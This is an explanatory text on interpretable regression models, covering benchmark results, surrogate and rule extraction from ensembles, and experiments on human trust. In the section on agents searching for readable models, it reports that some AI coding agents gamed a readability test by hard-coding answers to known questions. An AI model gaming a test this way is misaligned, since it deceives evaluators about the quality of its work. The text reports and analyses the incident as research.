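Billa and colleagues compared nine interpretable regression methods on 137 data sets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks, a public collection. In each of four rounds, they used half of the cases for training, a quarter for choosing each method's settings and a quarter for testing. A method's score on a data set is its median R² over the four rounds. Ranked by these scores, the methods fall into three tiers:

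| Tier | Methods |
|---|---|
| 1 | EBM |
| 2 | Symbolic regression; IGANN, which adds up curves like an EBM but draws them with small neural networks; polynomial equations with a lasso penalty |
| 3 | Single trees, nearest neighbours, linear regression, lasso, generalized linear models |

EBMs ranked significantly higher than symbolic regression, but their R² values did not differ significantly. Apparently, EBMs often had the higher R², but by small margins. Within the lowest tier, trees tended to have a higher R² than linear models.

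The trees ranked low, and behind EBMs, partly because the researchers kept them small enough to read. They allowed at most six questions in a row, because deeper trees can have hundreds or thousands of nodes. The limit was lower for data with few inputs. With four inputs, for example, a tree could have only three questions in a row, and so at most eight leaves. An EBM, by contrast, could have a detailed curve for every input and up to two terms for pairs of inputs.

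Some of the 137 data sets may also be artificial. Billa and colleagues removed those labelled as synthetic, since many of these come from exact physical equations and would favour methods that can reproduce a formula. But *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection and kept only 58 regression data sets after dropping a group of duplicated artificial ones named after the statistician Jerome Friedman. If many of the Friedman data sets are among the 137, the results may overstate the accuracy of methods that fit smooth curves and formulas.

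The better methods also take longer to train. EBMs, IGANN and polynomial equations needed 10 to 100 times as much computing time as the simplest methods, and symbolic regression used the full five minutes allowed.

The study ranks interpretable methods against one another but includes no ensembles, so it doesn't show how much accuracy they give up compared with boosting. It also leaves out model trees and rule learners. It found that optimal trees were smaller than ordinary trees and about as accurate, but it compared tree sizes only for classification.

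### Predicting outside the range of the training data

Billa and colleagues also tested the methods on shifted data. They sorted the cases by outcome, split them into quarters, and tested on each quarter after training on the other three.

Removing the top quarter of the eight houses means training without the two most expensive, priced at 460 and 540. A tree with constant leaves can then predict at most 380, the highest price left. A linear equation fitted to the other six houses predicts 405 and 449 for the two removed houses, which is closer but still too low.

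An additive model, such as an EBM, can also predict values above 380. The remaining small houses average 340 near the station and 220 farther out, and the large ones farther out average 300. Size therefore adds 300 − 220 = 80, and the model predicts 340 + 80 = 420 for a large house near the station, although the training data contain no such house.

EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN stayed at the top of the ranking on shifted data, while trees and polynomial equations fell and lasso held up comparatively well. But the comparison uses ranks, and a method can keep its rank while its errors grow considerably. The test is also artificial because it removes exactly one band of prices. In practice, a shift rarely does that and usually starts with the inputs, as when a bank begins lending in a new city.

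### Interpretable models beside forests and boosting

TabArena is a public benchmark for data in tables, with 51 data sets, 13 of them for regression. *TabArena* (2025) introduced it as the first such benchmark whose maintainers keep adding methods and results. According to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), TabArena measures regression error as the root mean squared error. This is the square root of the average squared error, so it is in the same unit as the outcome and can be read as a typical error.

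*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces TabArena's regression results as of October 2026. For each data set, TabArena measures how much lower the best method's error is than that of the method being compared, then averages this gap over the 13 data sets. The last column converts the average gap into an approximate error on a scale where the best method's error is 100.

| Method | Kind | Gap to the best | Error (best = 100) |
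|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained model | 0.7% | 101 |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 8.3% | 109 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 10.3% | 112 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 11.2% | 113 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 11.3% | 113 |
| Random forest | Averaged trees | 16.4% | 120 |
| EBM | Sum of curves | 16.9% | 120 |
| Nearest neighbours | Similar cases | 25.0% | 133 |
| Linear regression | Linear equation | 38.8% | 163 |

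All the methods except Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained model, had their settings tuned to each data set. The EBM was about as accurate as the random forest, and its typical error was about 8% higher than CatBoost's. With the same relative errors, if CatBoost's typical error on house prices were 50,000 euros, the EBM's would be about 54,000 and Kumo-Tabular's about 45,000.

Ranks make the same 8% difference in error look much larger. TabArena also gives each method an Elo rating, a system from chess that counts only wins and losses. Tuned CatBoost has a rating of 1,497 and tuned EBM 1,105, so CatBoost should have the lower error on about nine data sets out of ten. The tiers found by Billa and colleagues are also based on ranks, so they may exaggerate small differences.

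With only 13 data sets, the results are uncertain. The EBM's rating has a margin of error of 185 points on the lower side, far more than the 26 points that separate it from the random forest.

TabArena also lists a version of each tuned method that combines several models with different settings. This reduces the EBM's gap slightly, to 16.4%. The combined EBM is almost as easy to read as a single one, because an average of sums of curves is also a sum of curves, though it may include more feature pairs. An average of several trees is harder to read than a single tree.

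Single trees, model trees and rule learners are missing from TabArena, so the evidence for them comes from smaller studies. Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2023), in *SupRB in the Context of Rule-based Machine Learning Methods*, tested a rule-set learner from the University of Augsburg. Each SupRB rule gives a range for every input and a linear equation for the cases within those ranges. The program alternates between two phases:

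1. It looks for new rules, preferably around cases that the current model predicts badly. It scores each rule by its accuracy and by how much of the input space it covers.
2. It picks a small subset of all the rules found so far that together predict well.

When several rules apply, SupRB averages their predictions, giving more weight to rules with smaller errors and more training cases. Its errors were slightly larger than those of random forests but smaller than those of single trees, and its models were substantially smaller than the models either method produced. Heider and colleagues also found that its results varied less between runs than those of XCSF, an older rule learner in the same family.

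Two examples from earlier sections can be compared by typical error. On the income survey, the four-leaf tree left 72% of the variation unexplained and boosting left 45%, so the tree's typical error was about 26% higher (√(0.72/0.45) = 1.26). On the Ames house prices, Cubist's 14 rules had a typical error about 9% higher than its own ensemble with the neighbour correction. Each example comes from a single data set, but they suggest that a very small tree gives up much more accuracy than an EBM or a longer list of equations.

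Other researchers dispute that there is any trade-off. Billa and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on additive models, as strong evidence against one. In that comparison, EBMs and IGANN offered some of the best combinations of accuracy and interpretability. This is consistent with TabArena's results if interpretable models are compared with a random forest, but not if they are compared with the best method available.

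### Pretrained tabular models

Pretrained tabular models hold the first twelve places in TabArena's regression ranking. These are neural networks that their developers train once, on a very large number of tables. A modeller gives the model the training cases together with the new cases, and it returns predictions without fitting a separate model to the data. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that one such model needs one to two seconds of training time per 1,000 cases.

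The regression network of Cheng and colleagues, which ranks seventh, has about 30 million parameters and was trained entirely on artificial tables. Its prediction for a house depends on those parameters and on all the sales supplied with the house. It contains no printable rules or curves for house prices. Cheng and colleagues cite a study which found that different models of this kind end with a simple step that relies on training cases similar to the one being predicted. That makes them somewhat like nearest-neighbour models, but with a measure of similarity that nobody can read.

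Their lead depends on the test. Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a benchmark with 44 regression data sets. Some of its tests use data from later periods or whole groups of cases that the training data didn't include.

| | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|
| Extra error of tuned LightGBM over Kumo-Tabular | 12% | 5% |
| Extra error of tuned linear regression over Kumo-Tabular | 62% | 29% |

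The percentages are approximate. The two benchmarks also use different data sets, so the harder tests may not be the only reason for the smaller gaps. BeyondArena doesn't include EBMs.

AI agents can improve these models further. In *TabFM-Auto* (2026), coding agents wrote programs that prepare the data for a pretrained model called TabFM. These programs reduced TabFM's error on all 13 TabArena regression data sets, by about 3% on average. The largest reduction was 17%, on aerofoil noise, where the names of the inputs suggest known physical formulas. Interpretable models could probably benefit too, since a quantity calculated from a formula can also be an input to a tree or an EBM.

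### The set of near-best models

Rudin's argument that noisy data often allow many nearly equally good models, some of them simple, can be made precise. For a given class of models, such as all trees with up to 50 leaves, the near-best set contains every model f for which

error(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × (lowest error in the class)

where ε is a tolerance chosen by the user, such as 0.1 for 10%. Some researchers add a fixed amount to the lowest error instead. The usual name is the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. The larger the set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model.

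Noise can make the set larger. Suppose houses of the same size and location differ in price because of features missing from the data, such as kitchens and gardens. If these differences are unrelated to a model's errors, their variance adds to its mean squared error. The four-leaf tree has a mean squared error of 1,000 on the eight houses. If the noise has a standard deviation of 100, the total is 1,000 + 100² = 11,000, and the typical error is the square root of that, about 105.

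| Model | Typical error without noise | With noise of 60 | With noise of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tree with two equations | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Single linear equation | 22 | 64 | 102 |
| Four-leaf tree | 32 | 68 | 105 |
| One-question tree | 71 | 93 | 122 |

With a tolerance of 10%, only the model tree is in the near-best set when there is no noise. The set also includes the linear equation when the noise is 60, and the four-leaf tree as well when the noise is 100. The one-question tree is too inaccurate to be included at any of these three noise levels.

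Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr suggest running several different methods as a quick check for whether a simple and accurate model is likely to exist. If the methods score about the same, the set of near-best models is probably large, and searching for a simple one is worth the effort.

### Does the argument hold for regression?

On the TabArena benchmark, interpretable models called explainable boosting machines (EBMs) match the accuracy of random forests. Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction in 2001, but newer methods are more accurate.

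It holds less well for small trees and linear equations. On TabArena, linear regression's error is about 62% higher than the best pretrained model's. By Semenova and colleagues' check, a gap this wide suggests that very simple models will often give up considerable accuracy.

Noise also affects regression and classification differently. Suppose one model predicts which borrowers would normally default with 98% accuracy and another with 90%, but unforeseen events then reverse 30% of the outcomes at random. The measured accuracies fall to 69% and 66%, so the gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to about 3. In regression, added noise leaves the gap in squared error unchanged, though the relative difference becomes smaller. In the table above, the gap between the model tree and the four-leaf tree is 1,000 in every column.

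This matters when someone uses the prediction as a price. The four-leaf tree undervalues a near house of 110 m² by 40,000 euros, whatever the noise. Noise makes the error harder to detect in a single sale, but the error doesn't cancel out over thousands of sales. An insurer with the same kind of error would undercharge one group of customers and overcharge another, and a competitor with a better model could attract the overcharged customers.

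The benchmarks also suggest that interpretable models give up more accuracy in regression than in classification. Billa and colleagues found clear tiers of models in regression, but no stable ranking in classification apart from a slight advantage for EBMs and a poor result for one older method. On TabArena's 38 classification data sets, the tuned EBM is ahead of the tuned random forest and about 5% behind CatBoost, compared with 8% in regression. The two tasks use different error measures, so this comparison is rough. Still, evidence from credit scoring or other yes-or-no predictions may make the loss in regression look smaller than it is.

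Greedy growth seems to reduce the accuracy of small regression trees only slightly, so Rudin's objection to greedy programs matters little here. Her manhole project provides a stronger objection. A readable model can help people find faults in the data, but benchmarks can't measure that benefit because every method gets the same fixed data.

### Agents that search for readable models

If accurate simple models exist but the usual programs miss them, a broader search might find them. Singh and colleagues used AI coding agents for such a search. An agent wrote a new regression method, tested its accuracy and readability, and used the results to write the next version. Nine runs produced 467 methods, which the researchers compared with 16 existing ones on 65 data sets, each limited to 1,000 cases and 50 inputs.

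Readability was measured by giving a language model the printed form of a fitted model and asking questions such as what the fitted model would predict for certain inputs or which input value would produce a given prediction. The agents could see 43 of the questions during the search, and the readability scores below come from 157 others. The accuracy rank runs from 0 for the most accurate method to 1 for the least accurate.

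| Method | Rank by error | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5, a pretrained model | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM, written by an agent | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline, written by an agent | 0.36 | 80% |

Ordinary linear regression had the highest readability score of the existing methods, 69%, but the most readable of these methods ranked only between 0.60 and 0.82 for accuracy. HingeEBM therefore seems to be as accurate as a pretrained model and as readable as a linear equation.

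However, HingeEBM predicts with bent lines, while the equation it prints gives a single slope for each input. For example, if the predicted price rises by 5,000 euros per square metre up to 80 m² and by 3,000 beyond that, the printed slope might be 4,000. Eight of the ten agent-written models that Singh and colleagues examined closely had a display designed separately from the predictor, though not all of these displays simplified as much. When the printed equation differs from the program, it is a surrogate, and readers need to know how closely it matches the program (its fidelity).

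Some agents cheated by making their models print the answers to the 43 known questions. The researchers caught this because those models scored much lower on the other questions. No people took part in the tests, and Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well the scores reflect readability for humans. Most of the ranked methods were the agents' own, so a small difference in rank is weak evidence of the size of the difference in error.

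The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that better interpretable methods have yet to be found. It was also cheap. Singh and colleagues estimate that three months of a $100 subscription would cover the runs with one of the two agents.

### What predicts the size of the loss?

Noise and sample size work together. The mean of a leaf with n training cases is itself uncertain, with an expected squared error of σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For a tree with k leaves and N training cases, the average cost of this uncertainty is about

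k × σ² / N

With noise of 100 and 1,000 sales, each leaf adds 10 to the squared error. A tree with 64 leaves could remove nearly all of the four-leaf tree's squared error of 1,000, but its 60 extra leaves would add 600, so the typical error would fall by less than 2%. With 200 sales, the extra leaves would add 3,000, making the small tree more accurate. With 100,000 sales, they would add only 6, so the larger tree would keep almost all of its reduction in error. The accuracy lost by using a simple model therefore tends to grow with the amount of data, up to a limit set by the noise.

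Symbolic regression fits this pattern. Billa and colleagues found that it did very well on small data sets but less well on large ones. Tripling its time limit on ten large data sets made almost no difference. Its formulas stayed short however many cases there were, probably because the program penalises length too heavily to use the extra information.

Simple models are no longer guaranteed to be competitive on small data sets. *TabArena* reported in 2025 that pretrained models did especially well on them. These models have already learned from many other tables which patterns are plausible, so they depend less on the cases in the new table.

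Interactions are the main weakness of additive models. For the eight houses, leaving out the interaction between distance and area lowers an EBM's R² by only 0.04. But in the earlier example of four houses, where size raises the price near the station and lowers it farther out, separate curves for size and distance explain none of the variation in price. Adding a term for the pair would solve this, but pairwise terms can't capture an effect that depends on three inputs at once.

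The shape of the relationship between the inputs and the outcome determines which interpretable model loses the least accuracy. If the outcome follows a straight line, a tree with constant leaves needs twice as many leaves to halve its error, while a linear equation or a model tree can fit the line with a single slope. Billa and colleagues found that trees did poorly on highly linear data and that linear models did poorly on strongly curved data, where symbolic regression excelled. When one input was closely correlated with the outcome, all the methods performed about equally well, so choosing the simplest gives up little accuracy.

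They also measured smoothness, by checking how well the most similar case predicts each outcome. Every method did worse where similar cases had very different outcomes. The best predictors of a data set's difficulty were smoothness, linearity and the strongest single correlation, and a model based on all the measured characteristics explained 64% of the variation in difficulty. But a data set that is difficult for interpretable models may be just as difficult for boosting. If similar cases differ because of noise, choosing a simple model sacrifices little accuracy. If they differ for real local reasons, such as a price that changes from street to street, an ensemble with enough data can learn differences that a short formula can't.

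EBMs, trees, polynomial equations and especially nearest neighbours did worse when there were many inputs. Linear models and symbolic regression were less affected. The symbolic regression program first selects at most 12 inputs, which keeps the search manageable.

Before choosing a model, a modeller can boost twice, once with one-question trees and once with deeper ones, to estimate how much accuracy is lost by leaving out interactions. If both versions have about the same error on test cases, an additive model loses little accuracy on these data. If the deeper trees are clearly better, the modeller can add a few pairwise interactions to the additive model and see how much of the gap remains.

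## Can an ensemble be condensed into a model people can read?

Feature attributions explain an ensemble's predictions one at a time. Someone who wants an overview can try to condense the ensemble's hundreds of trees into one short model. The three main approaches are training a readable model on the ensemble's predictions, finding or building a single tree that represents the others, and extracting a few rules from the trees.

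### Training a surrogate on the predictions

A surrogate model is a readable model that approximates another model. To build one, the modeller replaces the outcomes in the training data with the ensemble's predictions and fits a tree or an equation to them. For example, the boosted model with two trees described earlier predicts 480 for large houses near the station and 360 for small ones. Farther out, it predicts 320 for large houses and 200 for small ones. The best one-question tree for these predictions gives 420 near the station and 260 elsewhere.

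In this example, the surrogate's R² is 0.64 against the ensemble's predictions (its fidelity) and 0.56 against the actual prices (its accuracy).

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, describe a surrogate called SLIM, which they developed at the US bank Wells Fargo. SLIM is a model tree, and the program builds it in four steps:

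1. Fit one equation to the ensemble's predictions for all the training cases. The equation may be linear or a sum of curves, but it has no terms for interactions.
2. For every input and a range of cut-offs, divide the cases in two, fit a separate equation to each part and add up the squared errors. Keep the question with the lowest total.
3. Repeat step 2 within each part until the error barely falls or the tree reaches its maximum depth.
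4. Remove branches that contribute little. If the equations in the leaves are still long, shorten them with a lasso penalty.

If the curves fit well, a new question can reduce the error only where the effect of an input differs between the two parts, so the questions in the tree indicate interactions between inputs. Suppose an ensemble reproduces the prices of all eight houses. A single linear equation leaves a squared error of 4,000. Splitting the houses at 80 m² reduces the error to 800, and splitting them by distance reduces it to zero, so SLIM picks distance and ends with the same two equations as M5.

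M5 chooses its questions before it fits any equations, whereas SLIM fits two equations for every candidate question. With 100 inputs and 50 cut-offs each, SLIM fits 10,000 equations to choose one split. To save time, it computes the necessary sums once for each range of values and reuses them.

Hu and colleagues applied SLIM to a boosted model of hourly bike rentals. The surrogate has three leaves, one each for days off, cooler hours on working days and warmer hours on working days. Rentals peak at commuting times on working days and between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. on days off. Fidelity on test cases was 0.986. However, each leaf has a separate curve for up to ten inputs, so the model takes longer to read than a tree with three constant predictions.

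### Choosing or building a representative tree

Choosing a representative tree requires access to the ensemble's trees, not just the predictions used to fit a surrogate. The simplest method picks the tree with the smallest average distance from the others in the forest. The distance can be based on the trees' predictions or the inputs they use. The chosen tree is usually as large as the others and may contain questions about irrelevant inputs.

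An artificial representative tree (ART) is a new tree made from the forest's questions. Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Prediction*, describe how a program builds it:

1. Collect the questions that occur in the forest.
2. Turn each question into a one-question tree, measure its average distance from all the trees in the forest, and keep the closest.
3. Try adding each question to each leaf, and keep the addition that brings the tree closest to the forest.
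4. Stop when no addition reduces the average distance or when the leaves would contain too few cases.

Each leaf then predicts the mean outcome of the training cases that reach it.

Suppose a forest has ten trees and three possible inputs. Seven trees use area and distance from the station, and three use garden size and distance from the station. One way to measure the difference between two trees is the share of inputs that only one of them uses. A tree that uses only distance from the station differs from every tree in the forest on one of the three inputs, so its average difference is 0.33. Adding area reduces the average to 0.20, but then adding garden size raises it back to 0.33, so the program stops after adding area.

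With this measure, an input appears in the ART only if more than half of the forest's trees use it, which helps keep the tree short. But the measure ignores cut-offs and the order of the questions. Other versions give more weight to inputs near the top of a tree or compare predictions instead.

### Extracting rules from the trees

*Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (2014) introduced a set of algorithms that turn an ensemble into a rule list. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, summarise the steps:

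1. Turn the paths through the trees into rules.
2. For each rule, record its error on the observed outcomes, the share of training cases it covers and its number of conditions.
3. Remove redundant conditions.
4. Put the rule with the lowest error first. If rules tie, prefer the one that covers more cases, then the one with fewer conditions.
5. Recalculate the remaining rules on the cases not yet covered, pick the next rule, and continue. A default prediction applies to any case that matches no rule.

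Choosing the rules with the lowest error first can work badly in regression. In the four-leaf tree for the eight houses, the two rules for far houses have the lowest errors because those prices vary less. If the list is limited to four conditions, these two rules use them all. The near houses then share a default of 420, and R² is 0.63. The list in the section on rules reached 0.84 with three conditions because it divided the near houses instead.

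A short list can also take longer to use than a tree. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) proposes to measure this by the average number of conditions a reader has to check per training case. In a list, this includes the conditions of all the earlier rules. The three-rule list for the eight houses needs 2.75 conditions on average, while the tree that makes the same predictions needs 1.5. In the paper's tests on ten classification data sets, the extraction method RuleCOSI+ often produced the fewest rules but did poorly on this measure because its rules form a list.

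### Extraction as an optimisation problem

A program can also choose all the rules together instead of one at a time. Liu and colleagues treat every question and leaf in an ensemble as the possible end of a rule. A rule's output is the average outcome of the cases it covers, measured from the overall mean, and zero for all other cases. The program chooses rules and weights to minimise

½ × Σ (outcome − Σ weight × rule output)² + (1 / 2γ) × Σ weight²

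The outcomes are also measured from their mean, and γ controls a penalty on large weights. Two restrictions keep the model readable. First, the program can't choose both a rule and a longer rule that continues the same path. Second, each rule has a complexity score, and the chosen rules' scores can't total more than K. The score can be 1 for every rule, so that K limits the number of rules, or the number of conditions in the rule, so that K limits the rules' total length. It can also be the number of different inputs in the rule.

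Suppose the ensemble for the eight houses consists of the four-leaf tree and a one-question tree that splits at 80 m². Without the penalty on weights, the best model with two rules is:

- Start at 340.
- Add 160 if the house is near the station and has at least 80 m².
- Subtract 120 if it is farther away and has less than 80 m².

The two-rule model has an R² of 0.88, compared with 0.56 for the best tree with two leaves. If the limit is two conditions instead of two rules, the best model adds 133 for houses of at least 80 m² and subtracts 147 for far ones. It uses half as many conditions as the two-rule model, and its R² is 0.87.

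Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the error of the extracted model. Leaving out the weight penalty and a small term for the level of confidence, it has the form

error ≤ C × [lowest error possible within the budget + σ² × K × D × log(e × n × p) / n]

Here the error is the average squared distance from the true relationship at the training inputs, C is an unspecified constant, σ² is the variance of the noise, D is the maximum depth of the trees, n is the number of cases and p is the number of inputs. If the budget limits the number of conditions or different inputs instead of the number of rules, D drops out. The last term shrinks as the data set grows, so with enough data the model does about as well as the best combination of the ensemble's rules within the same budget, though with a budget of ten rules, for example, even that combination may not match the ensemble.

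The theorem also requires the program to find the best solution or come close to it. The exact algorithm took less than two seconds for 100 trees of depth 3 and 1,000 cases, but almost an hour for 500 trees of depth 4 and 10,000 cases. Two commercial solvers finished none of the twelve test problems within three hours. The accuracy tests used a faster approximate algorithm, which the theorem doesn't cover.

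The extracted rules nevertheless predicted well. The table gives R² on test cases for two examples.

| Data | Single tree | Ten extracted rules | Boosted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Across 25 data sets, models with ten rules had a median R² about 10% lower than the original ensemble's, and models with 25 rules about 5% lower. A 10% loss in R² increases the typical error more when the original R² is higher. A drop from 0.40 to 0.36 increases it by 3%, while a drop from 0.80 to 0.72 increases it by 18%.

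The advantage over FIRE, the best competing extraction method, was about 8% of R² for ensembles of depth-3 trees and 50% for depth-7 trees. FIRE can't shorten the rules it extracts, which is a bigger disadvantage when the trees are deep.

Liu and colleagues present the intensive care model as a scorecard. One rule subtracts 1.82 days if a certain airway pressure stays at or below 23.35 during the first 24 hours. Another adds 1.86 days if the patient has at least 22 different diagnosis codes. Four of the ten rules use the number of codes, but hospitals often finalise them only after discharge. A doctor who reads the scorecard can ask whether the number was known on the first day, and that question would be easy to miss in an ensemble of 1,000 trees.

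### Twelve methods compared

Mairhöfer and colleagues used 11 simulations and 67 real data sets to compare 12 ways to condense a random forest. Eight of the simulations and 28 of the data sets involved regression. The methods included SLIM, ART and inTrees, as well as RuleFit and SIRUS, which the researchers trained on the forest's predictions instead of the outcomes.

For regression, SLIM matched the forest's predictions best overall, coming closest on 23 of the 28 real data sets. A linear equation trained on the forest's predictions was among the three best methods on 14 data sets, though it beat SLIM on only three. The researchers recommend the linear equation where it does about as well as SLIM, because one set of coefficients is easier to interpret than several.

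The simulations had no such clear winner. Node Harvest, which averages overlapping rules, was the most consistently good method, but its models had up to 103 components. It also failed completely on 15 of the 28 real data sets and in eight of ten runs on another.

ART was the most compact method. In the regression simulations, it needed three or four decisions (questions or conditions), while a tree selected from the forest needed up to 671. SLIM also used few questions, but this count excludes the coefficients in its leaves.

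inTrees was the best method overall for classification on the real data sets, but for regression it was among the worst at predicting outcomes, and in some simulations its R² was negative. The researchers adapted it for regression by ranking the rules by error and keeping them until they reached a limit on conditions. As in the example of the eight houses, this probably left too many cases to the default.

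The study is limited because Mairhöfer and colleagues didn't tune the methods to each data set. Three of the packages they used, for inTrees, SIRUS and Node Harvest, are no longer in R's main archive because nobody had fixed problems with them, so a firm that adopts one may have to maintain it itself.

It is unclear how coarse the forests were, and so how well the results apply to forests with fully grown trees. The researchers set the minimum node size to 10% of the training cases. If this applied to every leaf, no tree could have more than nine decisions, and the forests would have been unusually easy to imitate. But one selected tree has 671 decisions, so it can't come from such a forest, and the researchers call the selected trees unconstrained.

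### Same predictions, different inputs

The study's central finding is that a model can match a forest's predictions without using the same inputs. In simulations with linear effects, the linear surrogate was among the best at matching the forest's predictions, but it used considerably different inputs. In two other simulations, the tree selected from the forest was the closest to the forest in its use of inputs but the worst at matching its predictions.

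Suppose again that the eight houses have 2, 3, 4 and 5 rooms in order of size. A forest that splits at 80 m² and a surrogate that splits between three and four rooms agree on every house. If the owner of a house with 70 m² and three rooms then enlarges the living room by 20 m², the forest's prediction rises but the surrogate's stays the same. High fidelity on existing houses is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate will match the forest after a change that breaks the usual link between size and number of rooms.

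In simulations, the researchers also know which inputs affect the outcome. One simulation had 100 inputs, only eight of which affected the outcome. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of inputs.

| Method | Relevant inputs used (of 8) | Irrelevant inputs used (of 92) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate | 8 | 22 |
| Tree selected from the forest | 8 | 92 |
| Node Harvest | 7 | 0 |
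| SIRUS | 6 | 0 |
| RuleFit | 5 | 0 |

The linear surrogate used all eight relevant inputs but also 23.9% of the irrelevant ones. A reader would see a list of 30 inputs and could not tell from it which eight matter.

However, an irrelevant input in the surrogate is not always a mistake. The selected tree is part of the forest, so the forest also used all 92 irrelevant inputs. A validator checking what the forest does should learn about them, while a scientist studying what drives the outcome is better served by a model that leaves them out. The measure of structural similarity doesn't settle whether including them is a mistake, because it compares only which inputs two models use. Two trees could use the same inputs in opposite ways and still count as identical.

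### The surrogate dilemma

Rudin's case against explaining black boxes implies that a modeller with a high-fidelity surrogate could use it instead of the ensemble, while a low-fidelity surrogate doesn't accurately describe the model that makes the decisions. For example, the one-question surrogate with a fidelity of 0.64 predicts 420 for every near house, while the boosted model predicts 360 or 480.

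However, a surrogate with high fidelity can still lose enough accuracy to matter. The SLIM model for bike rentals had a fidelity of 0.986, but its typical error was 9% higher than the boosted model's. A company might keep the ensemble for its predictions and use the surrogate as an overview. It should then check how far the two models differ on each case, because high average fidelity can hide large differences for a small group.

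Another reply is that even if the surrogate should replace the ensemble, the ensemble is still useful for training it. Outcomes contain noise, such as the new kitchen that added 100 to the price of one house. An ensemble trained on many houses smooths out some of this noise, so a tree trained on its predictions may find better questions than one trained on the raw prices. Hu and colleagues say that this smoothing makes their trees more stable. The ensemble can also provide more training data for the tree by predicting prices for houses that have never been sold.

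Their results allow a partial test. If the differences between a surrogate's predictions and its teacher's are unrelated to the teacher's errors, the surrogate's squared error should be about the teacher's squared error plus the squared differences. If the surrogate's error is lower than that sum, the surrogate has corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. All the figures are mean squares on test cases.

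| Data | Teacher's error | Departure from the teacher | Sum | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation without interactions | 0.265 | 0.013 | 0.278 | 0.251 |
| Simulation with interactions, 32 leaves | 0.294 | 0.071 | 0.365 | 0.289 |
| Simulation with interactions, 12 leaves | 0.294 | 0.123 | 0.417 | 0.355 |
| Bike rentals, 3 leaves | 0.157 | 0.028 | 0.185 | 0.186 |

In the simulation without interactions, the surrogate was more accurate than its teacher, and its error was very close to the noise level of 0.25, which no model can beat on average. With interactions, the larger surrogate was also slightly more accurate than its teacher. On the bike data, however, the surrogate was less accurate than its teacher. The simulations suited SLIM because their outcomes came mostly from sums of smooth curves.

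### Does a teacher beat fitting the tree directly?

A surrogate that predicts better than the model it imitates might predict just as well if it were fitted directly to the outcomes, so it should be compared with the same kind of model fitted that way. Hu and colleagues say that a single model tree fitted directly to the outcomes doesn't predict as well, but they give no figures.

Mairhöfer and colleagues included an ordinary tree fitted to the outcomes and the same kind of tree fitted to the forest's predictions. In a simulated digit-recognition task, the tree fitted to the forest's predictions ranked just ahead of the one fitted to the outcomes. The order reversed when the researchers added 17 irrelevant inputs, although smoothing might have been expected to help there. In a regression simulation with a few large effects, the tree fitted to the outcomes was the most accurate of all the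 models. On the real regression data sets it ranked below SLIM, but SLIM has equations in its leaves, so the difference may have nothing to do with learning from another model's predictions.

*Beyond Point Prediction* compares ARTs with direct trees of almost the same size on 21 real regression data sets. Errors were similar on most of them, and the direct trees were slightly more accurate on the rest. When the researchers repeated the analysis on different parts of the data, the ARTs chose inputs more consistently on nearly all the data sets. In a test on blood sugar levels in 3,683 people, the ARTs used almost the same inputs every time, but the direct trees again had lower errors.

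This consistency is partly built in, because the program chose the ARTs' questions by comparing which inputs the trees use, and the researchers judged stability by the same kind of comparison. The ARTs' predictions were not more stable than the direct trees' predictions, which varied less on some of the 21 data sets.

The clearest gains in accuracy come from methods that take rules from an ensemble but fit their weights to the real outcomes. Liu and colleagues compared their extracted rules with trees trained on the ensemble's predictions, at sizes from 5 to 30 rules, and the extracted rules were generally more accurate at every size. An ensemble may therefore be more useful as a source of candidate rules than as a source of predictions to train a tree on. However, a sum of rules is also more flexible than a single tree, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

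## Do people understand and trust interpretable models more?

Counts of rules and conditions measure a model's length, but only experiments with people can show whether a shorter or more transparent model helps them. Whether it does depends on what they are trying to do with it.

Suppose an estate agent values houses with the help of the linear equation from the first section, 212 + 3 × area − 64 × distance. For the house of 90 m² near the station it gives 450, close to the actual price of 460. An experiment could measure four different outcomes:

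| Outcome | Measure | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Gap between the model's prediction and the agent's guess of what it will be | Small |
| Reliance | Gap between the prediction and the agent's own final estimate, where the model is about right | Small |
| Error detection | The same gap, where the model is badly wrong | Large |
| Stated trust | The agent's rating of confidence in the model | In line with the model's accuracy |

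An agent who copies every prediction gets a perfect score for reliance but never catches a mistake. If the house has a collapsed roof, the equation still predicts 450, and the agent repeats that number. Trust is well founded when a person follows the model where it is accurate and departs from it where it isn't, so an experiment has to include both accurate and inaccurate predictions.

### Pricing flats with a visible or a hidden equation

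*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants used a linear regression model to help them estimate the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side.

The model used either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. All participants saw the same eight facts about each flat. Both versions had an R² of 0.82, and their rounded predictions were the same for all but one flat. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

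In the first experiment, 1,250 people priced ten flats for practice and learned the true price after each. Then, for each of twelve new flats, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, rated their confidence in it and gave their own estimate. A comparison group priced the flats without a model.

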